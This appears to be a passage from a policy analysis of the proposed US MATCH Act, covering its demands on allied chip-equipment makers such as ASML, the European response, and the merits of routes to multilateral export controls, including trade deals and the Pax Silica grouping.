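The power Europe has through ASML is limited. If the Netherlands withheld EUV machines from Taiwan, it would delay the chips that European data centres are waiting for. ASML also builds light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could block their export in return. Dutch ministers decide on ASML's export licences, so the Commission cannot offer or withhold them in a negotiation. So far Europe has mainly used its position to resist American demands.

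### What the bill would require of allies

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 2 April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. The original text would give US officials 60 days to list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips and the machines that China cannot make in comparable quality and quantity. Meanwhile, they would ask every ally that produces such machines to refuse licences for selling them to almost any buyer in China, and for supplying or servicing anything at the listed factories.

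After 150 days, the officials would either certify to Congress that all these allies had complied or name those that had not. They would then have to extend US controls to exports from the named countries. They could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

The bill would give BIS two ways to restrict Dutch machines meant for China. BIS could forbid the use of essential American components in them, such as the light sources from San Diego, or it could claim jurisdiction over the whole machine. The bill would abolish the 25 per cent *de minimis* share, so that any controlled American part would be enough for BIS to claim jurisdiction. It would also cover any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, and practically every modern machine contains one.

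If an ally adopted its own controls, the US could lift American controls on exports from that country, but would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules or licensing. The ally could therefore choose its legal instrument, but its controls would need to have "the same practical effect". The law would lapse after five years.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill before approving it on 22 April. U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) extended the deadline to 240 days, replaced the flat refusal of licences with a presumption of denial, and asked allies to require licences for servicing instead of banning it. The December text returned to 150 days, according to the South Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The December text names immersion DUV machines and some equipment for bonding chips together.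 Like the April version, it exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Chris McGuire, the former US official who had criticised BIS's guidance in May, told Reuters that the equipment rules were still weaker than in the original bill.

According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave it on 3 December. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) still reported a possible delay, but the bill's text, published later that day, included the measures. As of 9 December, the House expected to vote as early as that week. The Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill.

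The other two measures also affect allies. The Chip Security Act would require AI chips exported for data centres to have a safeguard against diversion. 부산일보 notes that this could include chips that South Korean companies buy, and the same reasoning applies to chips for a data centre in Frankfurt. Congress would then have imposed a technology security requirement on Europe before the EU had drafted any of those it promised in 2025. The AI Overwatch Act would require BIS to refuse all licences to export Blackwell-class chips to companies from China for at least 18 months. It would also write into law the 50 per cent cap on weaker chips and require the Commerce Department to show Congress each proposed licence for these chips at least 15 days in advance.

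### ASML's sales and servicing in China

Estimates of what ASML could lose vary. Stanciuc, citing POLITICO, puts China's share of ASML's revenue at nearly a third in 2025, while Reiners gives about a fifth. The figures probably refer to different years, since ASML expected its Chinese business to shrink in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, which is roughly €8 billion, or about a quarter of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. The loss would probably be smaller, because foreign-owned factories in China could keep buying and chipmakers elsewhere might buy some of the remaining machines.

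Servicing may matter more to China than new sales. Lithography machines need regular adjustment, spare parts and software updates, and a factory that cannot get them will gradually produce fewer good chips. The original bill defined servicing so broadly that it included remote troubleshooting, training and maintenance advice. Under that definition, an ASML engineer in the Netherlands could break the rule by answering a question from Shanghai by phone. Reiners points out that ASML would also have to break existing service contracts.

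How strictly the US would apply the law is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as taking decisions away from the Commerce Department, whereas Reiners expects the White House to keep considerable freedom. Both are partly right, because Congress can compel BIS to publish a rule but can hardly compel officials to pursue every breach. Even if enforcement were lax, ASML would have to obey the rule, since the next administration might enforce it fully.

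### Lawful sales and "no leakage"

The sponsors mainly argue that under uneven controls, an American company loses a sale and the Chinese factory buys a similar tool from an ally. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the bill in the Senate, said that this "puts American companies last", according to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* in support of the bill exaggerates when it claims that Dutch and Japanese companies face no matching restrictions. Both countries have restricted some of these exports since 2023, although the Dutch restrictions do not cover every DUV machine and allow more servicing than the bill would.

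The argument about fairness to American companies is strong for tools that deposit or etch layers of material, where American and Japanese companies compete directly. It is weaker for immersion lithography machines, which no American company makes. A ban on ASML's sales of these machines would protect American companies only indirectly, by keeping Chinese factories from filling the rest of a production line with non-American tools, so it has to be justified on security grounds.

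The Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders, which it called "unacceptable between partners". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limiting sales would make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. That is plausible, but China was already spending heavily on developing them, and a delay of several years could still be valuable while AI advances quickly.

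At the ministers' meeting on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing POLITICO. Several ministers raised the matter with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026). His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, arranged a trip to Washington at short notice for 9 December, the day after the text came out. According to trend.at's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026), the reason was the urgency of the matter.

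Šefčovič's claim that there is "no leakage" does not answer the MATCH Act's sponsors, who are complaining mainly about lawful sales. The Act is meant to stop sales such as ASML delivering a DUV machine to Shanghai with every permit that Dutch law requires. The claim is also too strong as a statement about unlawful exports. The EU introduced its contract clause against resale to Russia because European goods kept reaching Russia through other countries.

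The Dutch principle that each country sets its own export controls also has a limit. The United States may reasonably refuse to supply light sources for machines it thinks dangerous, just as a Dutch company may refuse to sell lenses. Claiming authority over a whole European machine because of one chip inside it is much harder to justify. The bill would allow both, but a compromise could keep only the power to refuse supplies.

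### Four routes to the same restriction

Governments have tried four ways of getting several countries to restrict the same goods.

| Route | Speed | Legal force | Legitimacy | Durability | Ally's incentive to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral regime | Often years; one member can block | None until each government changes its own law | High, since every member consents | Long | Its own law and its own view of the danger |
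| Small group of suppliers | Months | National law, often after an informal understanding | Good among governments; weaker if parliaments never see the terms | As long as the members agree on the threat | Its own law, and rivals under similar rules |
| Clause in a trade deal | Months to sign, often longer to carry out | From binding to none | Depends on how freely the weaker side signed | Depends on tariffs and elections | Good only if the reward depends on enforcement |
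| US law applied abroad | Days to months | Binds companies, not governments | Low | Until Washington changes it | Mostly fear for its companies' supplies |

Allies that agree to controls do not always enforce them. In the 1980s, Japan and Norway belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement's Cold War predecessor, but Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg still supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Japan toughened its law and hired more inspectors only after the affair became public in 1987 and Congress threatened Toshiba's sales in America.

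The history of ASML's machines suggests that the line between agreed and imposed controls is not sharp either. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chip-making tools in January 2023, after much American pressure, and never published it. The Dutch government announced its controls on 8 March, and they took effect on 1 September. In October 2023 BIS went further and required US licences to ship two older ASML models to certain Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government put the same models under its own licensing, so ASML applied to The Hague for licences instead of Washington.

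A US rule led to a Dutch one within a year, which can be read as a success for imposition. But the Dutch government kept the right to judge each sale, which makes it more likely that Dutch customs officers and intelligence services will help to enforce the rule. Under the MATCH Act as introduced, the Dutch government would have to refuse almost every sale. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027, so the government would also have to act faster than it did in 2023, when it was willing.

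For chip-making machines, the small group is the best of the four routes. Only a few countries make the critical tools, so they can agree quickly, and each can enforce the agreed controls under its own law. A small group would work less well for AI chips, because the many countries where resellers and data centres operate would also have to take part.

### Pax Silica

The US-led Pax Silica grouping is broader than a small supplier group. It is meant to strengthen the supply of AI technology, chips, raw materials and energy, and to make its members less dependent on China, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the Commission signed the grouping's declaration for the EU in June 2026. The Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined at about the same time, and Finland and Sweden were already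 members. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, puts the total at 24 countries, citing the Financial Times.

Tao also cites a Euronews report that the Commission considers the declaration a political statement without legal force, and that France has described the project as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The French charge is hard to reconcile with a declaration that imposes no obligations. It would be more convincing if Washington turned the grouping into the wider security pact that EU governments resisted in November.

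Pax Silica is therefore not an export control regime. Its new members include Costa Rica, Panama and Kazakhstan, which borders China and belongs to a customs union with Russia. These countries may be useful for minerals or manufacturing, but the Netherlands is unlikely to want to share intelligence about Chinese buyers with all of them. A smaller group of countries that make chips and chipmaking tools could still form within Pax Silica. Joining also did not visibly protect the EU from the MATCH Act, which Congress kept working on after the Commission signed.

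### Whether trade deals are a good vehicle

A trade deal looks attractive because it can offer an ally something in return for its help, which a multilateral regime seldom does. For a deal to work, both sides must agree enough about the threat, the exchange must be fair, the terms must last, and each side needs some way to check that the other is complying.

The Americans and Europeans share part of the threat. Šefčovič said the EU also wants to prevent the misuse of advanced technology against common security, according to BÖRSE ONLINE. But the Netherlands has less interest than Washington in slowing Chinese AI in general. It could agree to withhold machines from a factory that supplies the Chinese army but see no reason to stop sales to one that makes phone chips.

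Trade deals can work between governments with different priorities. If the Dutch care less than the United States about Chinese AI, the United States can compensate them for acting anyway. This works well for tariffs, because a customs office either charges the duty or does not. Compensation can also persuade a government to adopt an export control, but the control's effect depends on how hard officials look for breaches. A government that acts only for the compensation has little reason to look harder than it must. Trade deals are therefore most useful where a government already accepts the purpose of a control but hesitates over its cost.

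That cost can be hard to compensate for. A lower tariff helps German carmakers, but a ban on sales to China hurts ASML and its suppliers. China may also retaliate against companies unconnected to either measure. Reiners recalls that when Beijing restricted rare earths in 2025 in response to American trade measures, it made sure that European companies suffered too. That autumn, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, and carmakers across Europe soon warned that they would run out of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

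The rare-earth case suggests that an ally would get little protection from Chinese retaliation by letting Washington impose the control and telling Beijing it had no choice. Acting as a group would protect allies better, because China would have to punish several important customers at once. China also has a reason for restraint as long as ASML still services its machines there, which a complete servicing ban would remove. A fair deal would therefore leave some business in place and commit the United States to share the cost of retaliation, for example by supplying scarce minerals. The US-EU joint statement mentions cooperation on other countries' mineral restrictions but promises no supplies or compensation.

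Stability is the hardest condition to meet. In August 2025 the two sides agreed to cooperate on export controls, and sixteen months later Congress was about to set Europe a deadline. A president who makes a trade deal without Congress cannot stop Congress from legislating. Tariffs have been no more stable. On 30 November Šefčovič took note of an American assurance that the 15 per cent ceiling would hold, but he was responding to plans for new tariffs over excess industrial capacity. A trade deal can at least make the two promises depend on each other, so that the ally may suspend its export controls if the tariff rises. The EU's tariff law already works in a similar way. But China could stock up while a control is suspended in a tariff dispute, so security officials tend to dislike this solution.

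Trade officials can usually see whether a partner has cut a tariff or opened a quota, but not what happened to a server after it reached Johor. Lithography machines are much easier to track because they weigh many tonnes, ASML knows where it delivered them, and its engineers keep visiting them. A ban on servicing would end those visits, so Western governments would know less about the factories they worry about most. The committee's version of the bill handled this better than the original because it would require a licence for servicing. A government could then stop the work at a factory that makes chips for the army while letting engineers continue to visit the others.
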